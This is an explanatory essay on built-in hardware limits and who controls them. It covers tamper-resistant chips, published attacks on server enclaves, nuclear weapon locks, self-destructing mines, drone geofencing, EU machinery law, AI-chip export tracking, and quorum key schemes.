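Hardware that permanently disables a robot when it detects tampering will also disable some robots by mistake. If a company has 10,000 robots, and each one wrongly detects tampering once in fifty years on average, the company would lose about 200 robots a year. It could make the sensors less sensitive, but then they would miss more real tampering. Erasing a key that the maker can restore after an inspection is much cheaper than destroying a processor, but someone could deceive or bribe the maker into restoring the key.

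### Do thousands of security blocks help?

Petrie's off-switch is designed to resist physical attack by distributing thousands of licence-checking blocks throughout the chip. An attacker usually needs to succeed only once, but Petrie argues that here they would have to defeat every block without damaging the useful circuits beside it.

Suppose a chip has 1,000 blocks and a very capable attacker defeats each one with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The probability that all of them fall is

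0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4.3 × 10⁻⁵

The attacker's chance of unlocking any given chip is about 1 in 23,000. With a million locked chips, he would expect to unlock about 43, far fewer than the 10,000 or more that Petrie wants to protect against. But if he could raise his success rate to 0.9999 per block, he would unlock about 90 percent of the chips.

The calculation also assumes that the blocks fail independently. Suppose instead that there is a 1 percent chance that all of them share a flaw which defeats them together. The probability becomes

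0.01 + 0.99 × 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 0.01

or about 1 percent, roughly 230 times higher. Adding blocks would not help, since 10,000 of them would leave the total at 1 percent. A shared flaw is also worse than a lucky success on one chip, because it would probably unlock every chip of that design.

Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block in each chip. Some would use different signature methods, some would do without random numbers, and some would use no cryptography. If a chip needed two kinds of block to work, and each kind had an independent 1 percent chance of a shared flaw, the chance of both being flawed would be 1 in 10,000. But the two kinds would still come from the same factory and perhaps the same design team. If they accepted licences from the same authority, anyone who stole its keys would not need to defeat any blocks.

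The chip must also be unable to do useful work when any block is stopped. An attacker with a success rate of 0.99 per block still defeats about 990 of the 1,000, leaving only about 10 stopped. If the chip could do useful work with 20 blocks stopped, he would succeed more than 99 percent of the time. This is a realistic concern, because manufacturers already sell large chips with faulty sections switched off. Petrie therefore wants auditors to check that every route through the chip passes through several blocks. Redundancy makes it much harder to attack the blocks physically one by one, but its value depends on details of the layout that nobody can assess until somebody designs a real chip.

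### How commercial hardware fared in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that uses physical access to defeat the trusted execution environments in current Intel and AMD server processors. The equipment cost less than $1,000, according to CyberInsider. The team extracted secret keys and undermined attestation, so a machine could produce false evidence about what it was running. Nvidia's protection for AI chips relies on those processors, and the researchers told SecurityWeek that they had broken its attestation as well. Schneier (2025) concluded in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that after such an attack, which takes about three minutes, customers could no longer trust any of the three companies' protections.

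A team from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google demonstrated a cheaper attack, DDRop, in September 2026. The equipment cost under $200, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). On an up-to-date Intel system, the team could read a protected program's private memory and make a machine it controlled pass as a trusted one. It also defeated AMD's protection. Both attacks required control of the machine's software and brief physical access, which an owner has.

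AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix for TEE.fail, because physical attacks are outside the product's scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also called such attacks out of scope, and confirmed that the research extended to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors. The Hacker News (2025) reported that software countermeasures exist but would probably be expensive, and that there was no evidence of criminals using the attack. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that a proper fix would require changes to the processor's encryption hardware.

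The companies' position makes sense for the customers they had in mind. A business that rents a server wants protection from the cloud company's software and staff, and the cloud company keeps strangers out of the building. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, says the design assumes that whoever physically hosts the machine will not attack the chip. A behavioural limit often has to restrain that host. If a data centre's owner wanted to hide a forbidden training run, an attestation from these processors would be weak evidence of what he had run.

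AMD again declined to offer a fix in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, but in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* it announced updates for a different problem that also required physical access and lay outside the threat model. New firmware can correct the errors that some physical attacks exploit, but the owner of a machine with built-in limits would still have to install it.

Smaller chips are closer to what a robot would carry. Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (September 2026) reported that researchers had recovered a protected secret from a revised Raspberry Pi microcontroller, using about $250,000 of laboratory equipment. Raspberry Pi had built in defences against physical interference, invited researchers to attack the chip and fixed several of the flaws they found. The equipment cost more than a thousand times as much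 as DDRop's, which suggests that designing chips to resist physical attack helps. The comparison is rough because the two tests were so different, and somebody may find a cheaper way to attack the chip.

Expensive equipment is also reusable, so the cost per chip falls as an attacker unlocks more chips. If the equipment costs $250,000 and labour costs $1,000 per chip, unlocking ten chips costs $26,000 each, but unlocking ten thousand costs only $1,025 each. High equipment costs therefore deter a thief with one robot much more than a state with a warehouse of AI chips.

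The same month, AMD acknowledged in *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* (2026) that a researcher with specialised equipment could recover confidential configuration data from one of its older FPGAs, reconfigurable chips that engineers often use for interlocks. AMD advised customers to assume that the chip's guarantees don't apply once someone has physical possession of it and, where the risk is high, to consider a tamper-evident or tamper-responsive enclosure. None of these tests involved a chip inside such an enclosure, so they provide little evidence of how a Level 4 device would fare.

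AMD has begun to design chips for machines that strangers can reach. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, it presented a chip for robots and other "physical AI", with a threat model that includes swapped components and tapped connections. The chip can keep its memory in the same package as the processor, encrypts that memory and uses counters to detect old data, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD Versal Premium Gen2 at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). In November AMD was also adding protection to the back of the silicon, according to Amir's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (2026). These features address the kind of weaknesses that researchers have exposed, but AMD's presentation did not report how much it would cost to attack them.

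### What a mobile robot still lacks

A delivery robot can already meet several of the requirements. Its processor can permanently store a public key, accept only signed software and reject old versions. A battery-powered quartz clock that drifts by 20 parts per million gains or loses about ten minutes a year, which is accurate enough for a daily licence. Cooling is easier than in a data centre because a controller that uses a few watts can shed its heat through a sealed metal case.

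Hardware carried by a robot cannot rely on guarded surroundings to resist tampering. *TEE Anchor* points out that machines in tightly guarded data centres resist physical attacks better because attackers cannot get to them. Anyone can pick up a robot from the pavement. Cameras and guards could also watch a data centre's seals all day, but an inspector would have to find ten thousand robots scattered across a city to check theirs.

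A reliable tamper response is also infeasible for an ordinary robot. The enclosure's sensors would have to distinguish drilling from the jolt of hitting a kerb, and cooling in a laboratory freezer from ordinary cold weather. AMD rates its new chip for temperatures from −40 to 100°C, but a designer cannot tell from that range which temperature changes are suspicious. The sensors' battery would have to last for years in a machine that may spend months in storage. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists anti-tamper hardware as an unsolved problem even for AI chips, which cost far more than a robot's controller and rarely move.

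The motor is the hardest part to protect. A sealed speed checker sends its commands to the motor through a cable, and someone could unplug the cable and attach a different controller. The designer could put the control electronics inside a sealed motor and have them accept only authenticated commands from the checker. But anyone who gets through the casing can bypass the electronics and supply current directly to the motor's coils. Motors, gears and wheels also wear out, so mechanics need access to the parts that most need protection from tampering.

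For a grocery robot, slow gears behind a numbered seal are probably good enough. They contain no key to steal, a mechanic can check them at each service, and an attacker would have to buy and fit new parts for every robot. If one robot in a thousand goes too fast, the city can impound it. But a single altered armed drone could kill people before anybody inspected it. Its tamper response would have to work on battery power after a crash, even against an enemy with a laboratory.

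## Where have built-in limits been used, and did they hold?

Governments and manufacturers have built limits into nuclear weapons, landmines, drones and lorries, in some cases for more than half a century. Some are still in place, some existed for years without restricting anybody, and one manufacturer removed its limit with a software update.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

American nuclear weapons carry two kinds of limit. A permissive action link locks the weapon until somebody enters a code, so that a thief, an ally or a disobedient officer cannot set it off. Safety devices guard against accidents by keeping electricity away from the detonators until the weapon is deliberately used.

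The locks date from the early 1960s, when the United States kept nuclear weapons on its allies' aircraft in Europe. At one airfield, American inspectors found that the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) records President Kennedy's decision that June to buy locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. Later models permanently disable the weapon after too many wrong codes or an attempt to bypass the lock.

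Blair (2015), a former missile launch officer, wrote that until 1977 the code for Minuteman missiles in American silos was eight zeros, and that every launch crew knew it. If so, the code could not have stopped a crew from launching. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code, but Blair's evidence is strong. In the 1973 manual, the code switches are set to 00000000 under normal conditions, and the launch checklist has no step for entering anything else. Blair also quotes the official history of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles and began a programme in 1977 to remove the code from the launch centres. The quoted passage confirms that the crews had previously had the code, but does not give the digits.

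The command made the change to save money. To use fewer crews, it had to let one of the two officers on duty sleep, which meant replacing the rule that they watch each other. From then on, the code arrived with the launch order. The National Security Agency and US Strategic Command now supply the codes, according to the U.S. Air Force's *The myth of the big red button*.

Britain relied on submarine crews rather than code locks to prevent an unauthorised nuclear launch. The BBC reported in 2007 that submarine commanders could in theory launch without a code from the prime minister's office. According to AFP's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007), the defence ministry replied that such locks were "not relevant" because a launch takes a coordinated effort by key members of a crew of 150.

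### Accidents that resemble an attack

The safety devices have a better record. Plummer and Greenwood report in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* that American nuclear weapons were in 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980, without even a partial nuclear detonation. But the earliest accidents did not test the devices, because crews kept the nuclear material separate from the bomb until shortly before use. In the late 1950s designers began to seal the material inside, and safety came to depend on switches and on sensors that respond to the conditions of a real flight, such as acceleration or air pressure.

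In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two bombs. The parachute of one bomb opened. Weaver recounts in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that the break-up and the fall damaged or activated three of that bomb's four safety mechanisms, and that only a low-voltage switch prevented a detonation. The sensors could detect that the bomb was falling but not whether anyone had meant to drop it, because falling out of a damaged aircraft exposes a bomb to much the same conditions as a deliberate drop.

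Since 1968, the American standard has allowed at most a one-in-a-million chance that a nuclear weapon's components cause a nuclear detonation in an accident. The accident record cannot show that weapons meet this standard. Even if all 32 accidents had been fair tests, the absence of a nuclear detonation would be compatible with a risk as high as 9 percent per accident, at the 95 percent confidence level.

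Confidence in the standard comes from a redesign that engineers at Sandia National Laboratories began around 1970. They enclosed the critical parts in a barrier with two openings in series, each closed by a "strong link", a mechanical switch that opens only in response to a particular pattern, often of 24 steps. Most models lock after one wrong step. Twenty-four steps with two options each allow about 17 million patterns, so stray electricity is very unlikely to produce the right one. Other essential parts, the "weak links", fail in a fire before the barrier does.

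If two strong links each fail in one accident in a thousand, and they fail independently, both fail in one accident in a million. Plummer and Greenwood explain that designers use two different mechanisms to avoid a shared flaw. Petrie proposed mixing several kinds of security block in AI chips for the same reason.

The armed forces were slow to accept some of these devices. In the late 1950s the Army objected to sensors on missile warheads because another switch might stop a warhead from working when needed. Weaver reports that even in the 1970s and 1980s, urgent safety improvements routinely took years or decades to win approval and funding. In 1998 the oldest weapons in the stockpile still lacked the newer strong links, and their firing systems had no room for them.

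### Mines that stop working

An ordinary landmine can kill a farmer decades after a war, so some mines carry a timer that blows them up and a battery they cannot work without. Once the battery runs down, the explosive remains, but the mine no longer goes off when somebody steps on it.

The United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996), known as Amended Protocol II, made this design a legal requirement. The requirement covers anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter, or that soldiers lay by hand outside marked and guarded areas. Makers must design these mines so that no more than 10 percent fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days. If 10 percent survive the timer, the battery limit may fail in only one in a hundred of those, since 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.

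The protocol came into force in December 1998 and has 107 parties. Governments could delay compliance for up to nine years for mines they already had. The protocol requires such mechanisms in scattered anti-vehicle mines only "to the extent feasible" and sets no percentages for them. The percentages for anti-personnel mines are a design requirement, so a government can comply based on its own tests, without anyone counting the mines left in a field.

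The best-documented use in war came before the treaty, in the 1991 Gulf War. American forces scattered 117,634 self-destructing mines with timers set to 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days, according to *Military Operations* (2002), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. The Pentagon rated the self-destruct mechanism 99.99 percent reliable, based on tests of nearly 67,000 mines at proving grounds. POGO, an American watchdog group, pointed out that at that rate about 12 of the Gulf War mines should have failed. But a contractor that cleared part of the Kuwaiti battlefield reported a very large number of American duds, counting both mines and cluster munitions.

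The Department of Defense objected that the auditors had confused mines with other unexploded weapons and so exaggerated the mines' failure rate. The auditors replied that the department had produced no figures to contradict the contractor's main finding. According to POGO, other government studies of one type of anti-tank mine found dud rates of 7 percent and over 10 percent. Those rates are at least 700 times the Pentagon's figure, although American forces used only 432 mines of that type in the war.

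The Gulf War mines could have fallen short of the Pentagon's claim and still met the later treaty's standard. About 28,000 of them were anti-personnel mines, and the treaty would have allowed 2,800 of those to be unexploded after 30 days and 28 to be still active after 120 days. The contractor's finding therefore casts doubt on the 99.99 percent figure, but it does not show that the mines would have broken the treaty's rules or how many duds had flat batteries.

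Nobody had tampered with these mines. The army that laid them wanted them to expire because its own soldiers might have to cross the same ground, and some American commanders were reluctant to use mines at all for fear of duds. The limit fell short because the mechanism worked less well in war than it had at a proving ground.

### Drones that refused to fly near airports

The Chinese company DJI introduced geofencing for its drones in 2013. The drone compared its GPS position with a map of forbidden zones, warned the pilot, and would not enter a restricted area (Fortune, 2015). The geofence is an embedded monitor that enforces the area rule discussed earlier for the delivery robot. A pilot with a good reason to fly in a restricted area could get an unlocking licence from DJI after an employee reviewed the request.

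On January 13, 2025, DJI turned its no-fly zones in the United States into "enhanced warning zones". The app still alerts the pilot, but the drone no longer blocks the flight. DJI had made the same change in Britain and several EU countries from January 2024 (DJI, 2025). Owners install the update by connecting the app to the internet and pressing a button. DJI had strengthened the geofence the same way in 2015, with a "mandatory" update.

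The company gave several reasons. Aviation authorities hold the operator responsible for a flight, and none of those DJI deals with had made geofencing compulsory in more than a decade. They preferred Remote ID, a radio signal that identifies a drone in flight, like a number plate on a car. DJI's maps also did not always match the official American ones. Pilots who had instant official permission to fly near an airport still had to wait for DJI, which could delay police and rescue teams.

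These are reasonable complaints about a private company's control of public airspace, but they are as much a case for better maps and faster unlocking as for removing geofencing. DJI also argued that geofencing had always been "an educational - not an enforcement - tool", which is hard to reconcile with the fact that it stopped drones from taking off. The company reported no evidence of increased risk in Europe, but gave no figures.

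Some observers doubted the company's motives. The American government was restricting imports of some DJI drones, and heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* raised the possibility that DJI had lost interest in helping to protect American airspace. The company denied any political motive, and the earlier European change supports its denial. Newsshooter's *DJI Drone Update Eliminates Geofencing, Allowing to Fly in Restricted Zones Unlawfully* described the timing as surprising because a DJI drone had just collided with a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles. The collision came before the American update, so it is better evidence of gaps in the old system than of harm from the new one.

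### Speed limiters in lorries and cars

European law has required speed limiters in heavy lorries since the 1990s. They now hold goods vehicles of more than 3.5 tonnes to 90 km/h, and the driver cannot override them. In a modern lorry the limit is a setting in the engine's control software, so a workshop could change it. The limit is also crude, since a lorry with a working limiter can still drive past a school at 90 km/h.

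The owner of a lorry gains little by removing the limiter. Driving at 100 km/h instead of 90 saves 33 minutes on a 500 km journey, but air resistance rises by about 23 percent and the owner pays for the extra fuel. Many American haulage companies fit limiters voluntarily. Research for the US Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration in 2012 looked at the kinds of crash that a limiter could affect, and found that lorries with limiters had roughly half the crash rate of those without. Companies that choose limiters may also be more careful in other ways, so the limiters probably don't explain the whole difference.

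Cars have a weaker kind of built-in limit. Since July 2024 every new car sold in the EU has had intelligent speed assistance, which works out the local speed limit from road signs or a map and warns the driver or reduces power. The driver can override it by pressing the accelerator harder, or switch it off until the next time the car starts. Researchers at the University of Leeds tested an overridable system in British cars in the 2000s. It reduced speeding, but the drivers who most needed it, including young men, were more inclined to override it. An average override rate can therefore make such a system look more effective than it is, because the journeys on which drivers override it are often the fastest.

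### Why some of these limits lasted

The lorry limiter and the later nuclear locks each enforce a narrow rule, a single speed or a single code, which needs no map and no judgement about the circumstances. Their owners are few enough to inspect and have little to gain from removing the limit. Geofencing had none of these advantages. It relied on a map that was sometimes wrong, DJI had sold the drones to the general public, and many pilots had a legitimate reason to fly in areas the software blocked.

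Four examples are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, but the Minuteman code suggests that the motives of whoever controls the limit matter more than how narrow it is or how many owners there are. The missiles had one owner and a simple lock, but for years the lock stopped nobody because the owner cared more about being able to launch quickly than about stopping its own crews. The lock became a real obstacle when the same organisation wanted it to be one. Auto GCAS supports the same view, since pilots can switch it off but also want to avoid hitting the ground.

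The delivery robot does well on the first condition and badly on the last. If its customers live 2 km from the shop, a round trip takes 48 minutes at 5 km/h and 30 minutes at 8 km/h. Ignoring loading time, a company that removed the speed limit could make 60 percent more deliveries with the same robots. Few lorry owners have such a strong reason to tamper. A city that wants the limit to last would have to inspect the robots, or fine the company more than it earns from the extra deliveries.

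### The EU Machinery Regulation

From January 20, 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, will require built-in limits in many autonomous machines. It applies mainly to factory and warehouse robots, and probably also to robots that deliver groceries along the pavement. It excludes weapons and motor vehicles and leaves aircraft largely to aviation law, so it covers hardly any of the machines in the four precedents. It also excludes most household appliances.

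The Regulation says manufacturers must first remove hazards through design, then add protective measures against those that remain, and only then warn users about what is left. For the delivery robot, that means slow gears first, then a speed checker, and finally a warning label. DJI's update replaced a protective measure on its drones with a warning.

Section 1.2.1 of Annex III contains the main rules for machines that learn or that operate with varying levels of autonomy:

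- The control system must not make the machine act beyond "its defined task and movement space".
- Neither the machine nor its operator may change its settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning.
- Where software performs a safety function, the machine must record data about its safety decisions, and that data must be kept for a year.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

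The second rule still lets a robot learn. The delivery robot could discover a shorter route within its permitted area, but it could not teach itself that a smaller braking distance is usually enough. The first rule is only as strict as the manufacturer's definition of the task. "Deliver groceries on the pavements of this district at walking speed" rules out far more than "transport goods" does.

Section 1.1.9 requires safety-critical software to be adequately protected against accidental or deliberate corruption. The machine must be able to show which safety software it is running and must collect evidence of any change to its software, legitimate or not. In chip terminology, this makes the machine tamper-evident, but the section does not require it to disable itself when it detects tampering. Control systems must also withstand foreseeable attacks by "third parties", a term that describes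 hackers better than it describes owners who want faster deliveries.

Under section 1.2.6, a lost network connection or power supply must not create a hazard. The machine must still be able to stop, and its protective devices must either keep working fully or send a stop command. A manufacturer therefore cannot rely on a remote operator as the only safeguard.

The Regulation leaves the choice of technology to the manufacturer. If the manufacturer follows the official European technical standards, authorities presume that the machine complies. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, explains that an independent body must assess the design of some of the riskier machines, including those in which a learning system performs a safety function. Mahler regards the Regulation as a useful minimum that falls well short of a full law on robots. It protects health and safety, while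 the EU's AI Act also covers human rights.

### The 2026 Omnibus and the unions' objection

The EU's AI Act was due to apply alongside the Machinery Regulation, adding its high-risk requirements, on matters such as training data quality, bias and cybersecurity, to AI that performs safety functions in machinery. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took machinery out of the directly applicable part of the Act's high-risk regime. The stated purpose was to spare manufacturers from complying with two overlapping laws. The European Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

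In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026), two officials of the European Trade Union Confederation, object that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication and that the change followed sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry. Manufacturers may use the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani argue that a standard explains how to meet a legal requirement and cannot create a protection that the law leaves out. They also fear that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude systems such as AI-assisted braking.

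In one example, a forklift truck's AI is supposed to brake for pedestrians. A colleague of the driver steps out from behind some boxes, the AI fails to recognise him, and the driver has to brake. There is no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault.

The Machinery Regulation will fill part of that gap in January, because it requires a record of the safety system's decisions. But it has no specific rules on the AI's training data, and a fault in that data could affect every truck of the same model. The record is also kept only so the manufacturer can prove compliance when a national authority asks. The Regulation does not give the driver or the workers' safety representative a right to see it.

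## Who can change the rules, and who holds the keys?

A delivery robot that accepts only signed speed rules will accept any rule signed with the right key. Whoever holds the key can therefore lift the limit from ten thousand robots overnight, or ban them from half the city, whereas a careless control-room operator affects only the twenty robots on her screens. With on-board limits, a central authority no longer makes minute-to-minute decisions, but it still sets the limits. DJI used this power when it withdrew geofencing from its drones in the United States.

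A key's power depends on what it signs. An update key signs changes to the rules, so its holder, or a thief who steals it, can impose new ones. If nobody uses it, the old rules stay in force. A licence key signs permissions that expire, so its holder can stop the devices by not renewing their permission. A thief who steals a licence key can unlock devices but can't stop them, because the rightful holder can go on issuing licences to everyone else.

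### Four possible keyholders

The key could belong to the manufacturer, to one government, or to a quorum (a group in which a minimum number of members must sign). There could also be no key, as with the slow gears.

| Keyholder | Mistaken rule | Stolen key | Lost key | Coup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Corrects it quickly, if it wants to | The thief controls every device sold | Updates end, and devices that need licences stop | The new rulers order the company to sign |
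| One government | Corrects it when officials agree, while foreign owners have no say | The same, with rival states as likely thieves | The same | The new rulers have the key at once |
| Quorum | Corrects it once enough members agree | One key is not enough, unless one signature suffices | The others carry on, unless all must sign | The new rulers gain one signature, and perhaps a veto |
| Nobody | The mistake lasts as long as the hardware | There is nothing to steal | There is nothing to lose | The new rulers cannot change the limit, but can seize the devices |

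A stolen private key does the most lasting damage when the matching public key is in read-only memory, as in Petrie's off-switch. Read-only memory prevents an attacker from substituting a false public key, but it also prevents the authority from installing a new one. A designer could store several public keys from the start and use one-way fuses to retire any whose private key leaks, though this works only until the spares run out.

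Having no keyholder works well for gears that limit a robot to walking speed, about 5 km/h, because that limit is unlikely to become wrong, but it works badly for a map of forbidden areas, which needs updating as playgrounds open and close. In a coup it gives only partial protection, because the new rulers could not make the robots faster but could still use them to carry ammunition.

### The Clipper chip

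The US government tried to hold the keys to consumer hardware in April 1993, when the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip. The National Security Agency had designed the chip to encrypt telephone calls but leave the authorities a way to listen. Each chip contained its own secret key, and the government kept a copy split into two halves, each useless without the other. NIST, the standards agency, held one half and the Treasury Department held the other.

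With every call, the chip sent a short block of data that contained the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key. Investigators with legal authority for a wiretap would read the chip's serial number from the block, obtain both halves of the chip's key, and decrypt the call.

Formally, this was a quorum of two, but both agencies belonged to the executive branch and answered to the same president. A president who wanted to misuse the keys therefore had to overcome resistance only from his own officials. The encryption method was also secret, so outside experts could not check it properly.

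In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that with less than an hour of computing, a user could make the Clipper chip encrypt calls that the government could not decrypt with its stored keys. Criminals with some technical skill could therefore escape the wiretap, while ordinary users remained exposed to anyone who obtained those keys. Buyers could still get encryption without a government key, and few people outside the government wanted the phones. The project was effectively dead by 1996.

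### Nvidia, Beijing and the H20

Clipper came up again in a 2025 argument over AI chips. At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export rules. The American government had only just agreed to let sales resume. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking technology in exported chips.

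Nvidia denied that the H20 had any backdoor. In a blog post a few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips do not have kill switches and should not have them. He cited Clipper as a warning. He argued that a switch built into the hardware is a permanent flaw, outside the user's control, that criminals or hostile states would try to exploit. He did not object to optional software, such as a tool for finding a lost phone, if the user knows about it and consents.

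Reber's argument about a single point of failure is sound, and the table shows the same risk from stolen keys. His exception for optional software is less helpful to a regulator, because a switch that the owner controls protects the owner from thieves but doesn't restrain an owner who wants to break the rules.

The Chinese regulator published no evidence of a backdoor, but Nvidia could not easily prove there wasn't one, because the chip's design is a trade secret. The suspicion was enough to do damage, and within weeks Chinese officials were urging companies to avoid the H20. A foreign government may reject a chip simply because it cannot tell who holds the keys.

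### The Chip Security Act

The lawmakers' calls had already produced a bill in May 2025, when eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act. To stop smuggling to China, the bill would require chipmakers, before exporting a chip, to include technology that verifies its location, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Knowing where a chip is does not let anyone switch it off, so the requirement is much weaker than a licence.

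The version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is more flexible than the original and gives the Commerce Department more time. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text, which allows the security mechanism to be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including "periodic on-site audits". The department chooses which to require and has a year to do so, up from 180 days. It also has a year to write a rule requiring companies to report chips whose location they cannot confirm, including any with signs of tampering.

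Stronger mechanisms could take much longer. The department would have two years to assess them and then up to two more to require them, though it now "may" do so and is no longer obliged to. If the bill became law in December 2026 on those terms, the stronger measures might not be compulsory until the end of 2030. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, also objects that periodic inspections need not be random, so a smuggler with notice could move the evidence before the inspectors arrive. Requiring short-notice visits would solve that problem.

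The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist, co-sponsors the bill. He told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's own representatives had responded in private technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm Foster's account.

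The trade group and the engineers may both have been right, since a company can know how to build something that nobody has tested on a large scale. Trade associations wanted the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before the law took effect. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, calls this a catch-22, because nobody can validate a system worldwide without first deploying it. It also says that working prototypes already exist on Nvidia's H100 chips.

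Nvidia's conduct supports Foster. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the system now covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and uses server readings and signal delays to judge whether they are where they should be. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia made the software compulsory for newer cloud companies outside the United States. It still isn't a kill switch, but for those companies it is no longer the optional tool that Reber defended.

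Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He also told the senators that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling and that "no company alone" could stop it (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). That week, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, endorsed adding a set of chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year.

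The Chip Security Act is one of three export-control measures in the House's final version of the bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated bill on December 8. As of December 9, Congress had not passed it, though the House could vote that week. In July, Beijing had denounced the plan to include the three measures, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

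### What location checks can achieve

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The true figure is very uncertain, because investigators know only about the schemes they have detected. Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, co-author of a report on location checks from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. His team compared in-person, postal and video inspections, inventory software, and several ways of locating a chip remotely. It assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only in-person inspections and a method called ping-based verification met all four criteria.

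In ping-based verification, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after t milliseconds shows that the chip is at most

d = 200 × t/2 = 100t km

away. Suppose a company says its chip is in Singapore, and a server there gets a reply in 5 milliseconds. The chip must be within 500 km, which rules out mainland China. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the limit is 4,000 km. That circle includes much of China, but a slow network in Singapore could cause the same delay. A late reply is therefore a reason to investigate and does not prove smuggling.

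The chip also has to sign its reply, or another machine could answer in its place. The method therefore depends on keeping the signing key secure, and researchers broke Nvidia's attestation in 2025 with physical access and cheap equipment. A chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it, since a customer in China can rent a chip in Singapore over the internet. According to a former White House official quoted in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), the defence bill would also have the Commerce Department require licences for remote access.

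CSET's researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. Feldgoise still wants inspections as a supplement, particularly to follow up suspicious results, and says pings have serious limitations. The simulations compare the two methods with each other, so they don't establish how much smuggling either would prevent. CSET considers the amount of deterrence unknowable. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund suggests on-site audits for sites that cannot answer pings because they have no outside connection.

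Foster wants to go further. He told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted regulators to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Newsroom America reports that he now intends to introduce a bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip, with a check before the chip could connect. If exported chips needed such licences, one government would hold a key that data centres around the world depended on. A foreign buyer would then have the same reason to refuse the chips as to refuse a Clipper phone.

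### A quorum for AI chips

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, the proposed processors that check an AI chip's work against agreed rules, are meant to be acceptable to rival governments. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, propose that several parties control the rules together. A new set of rules would take effect only if all the approvers, or alternatively a supermajority, agreed to it, so no single member could impose one.

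The choice between the two matters a great deal when keys go missing. Suppose five governments hold one key each, and in any year each key has a 2 percent chance of being stolen and a 2 percent chance of being lost, all independently. If all five must sign, a thief needs every key, and his chance is 0.02⁵, or about 3 in a billion. But a single lost key blocks every update, and the chance of losing at least one is

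1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096

or nearly 10 percent a year. If any three signatures are enough, a thief needs at least three keys, and the chance that he gets them is

10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.00008

or about 1 in 13,000. Updates stop only if at least three keys are lost, which has the same probability. A single keyholder would face a 2 percent risk of each. Backup copies would make a loss less likely, but they would also give a thief more places to look.

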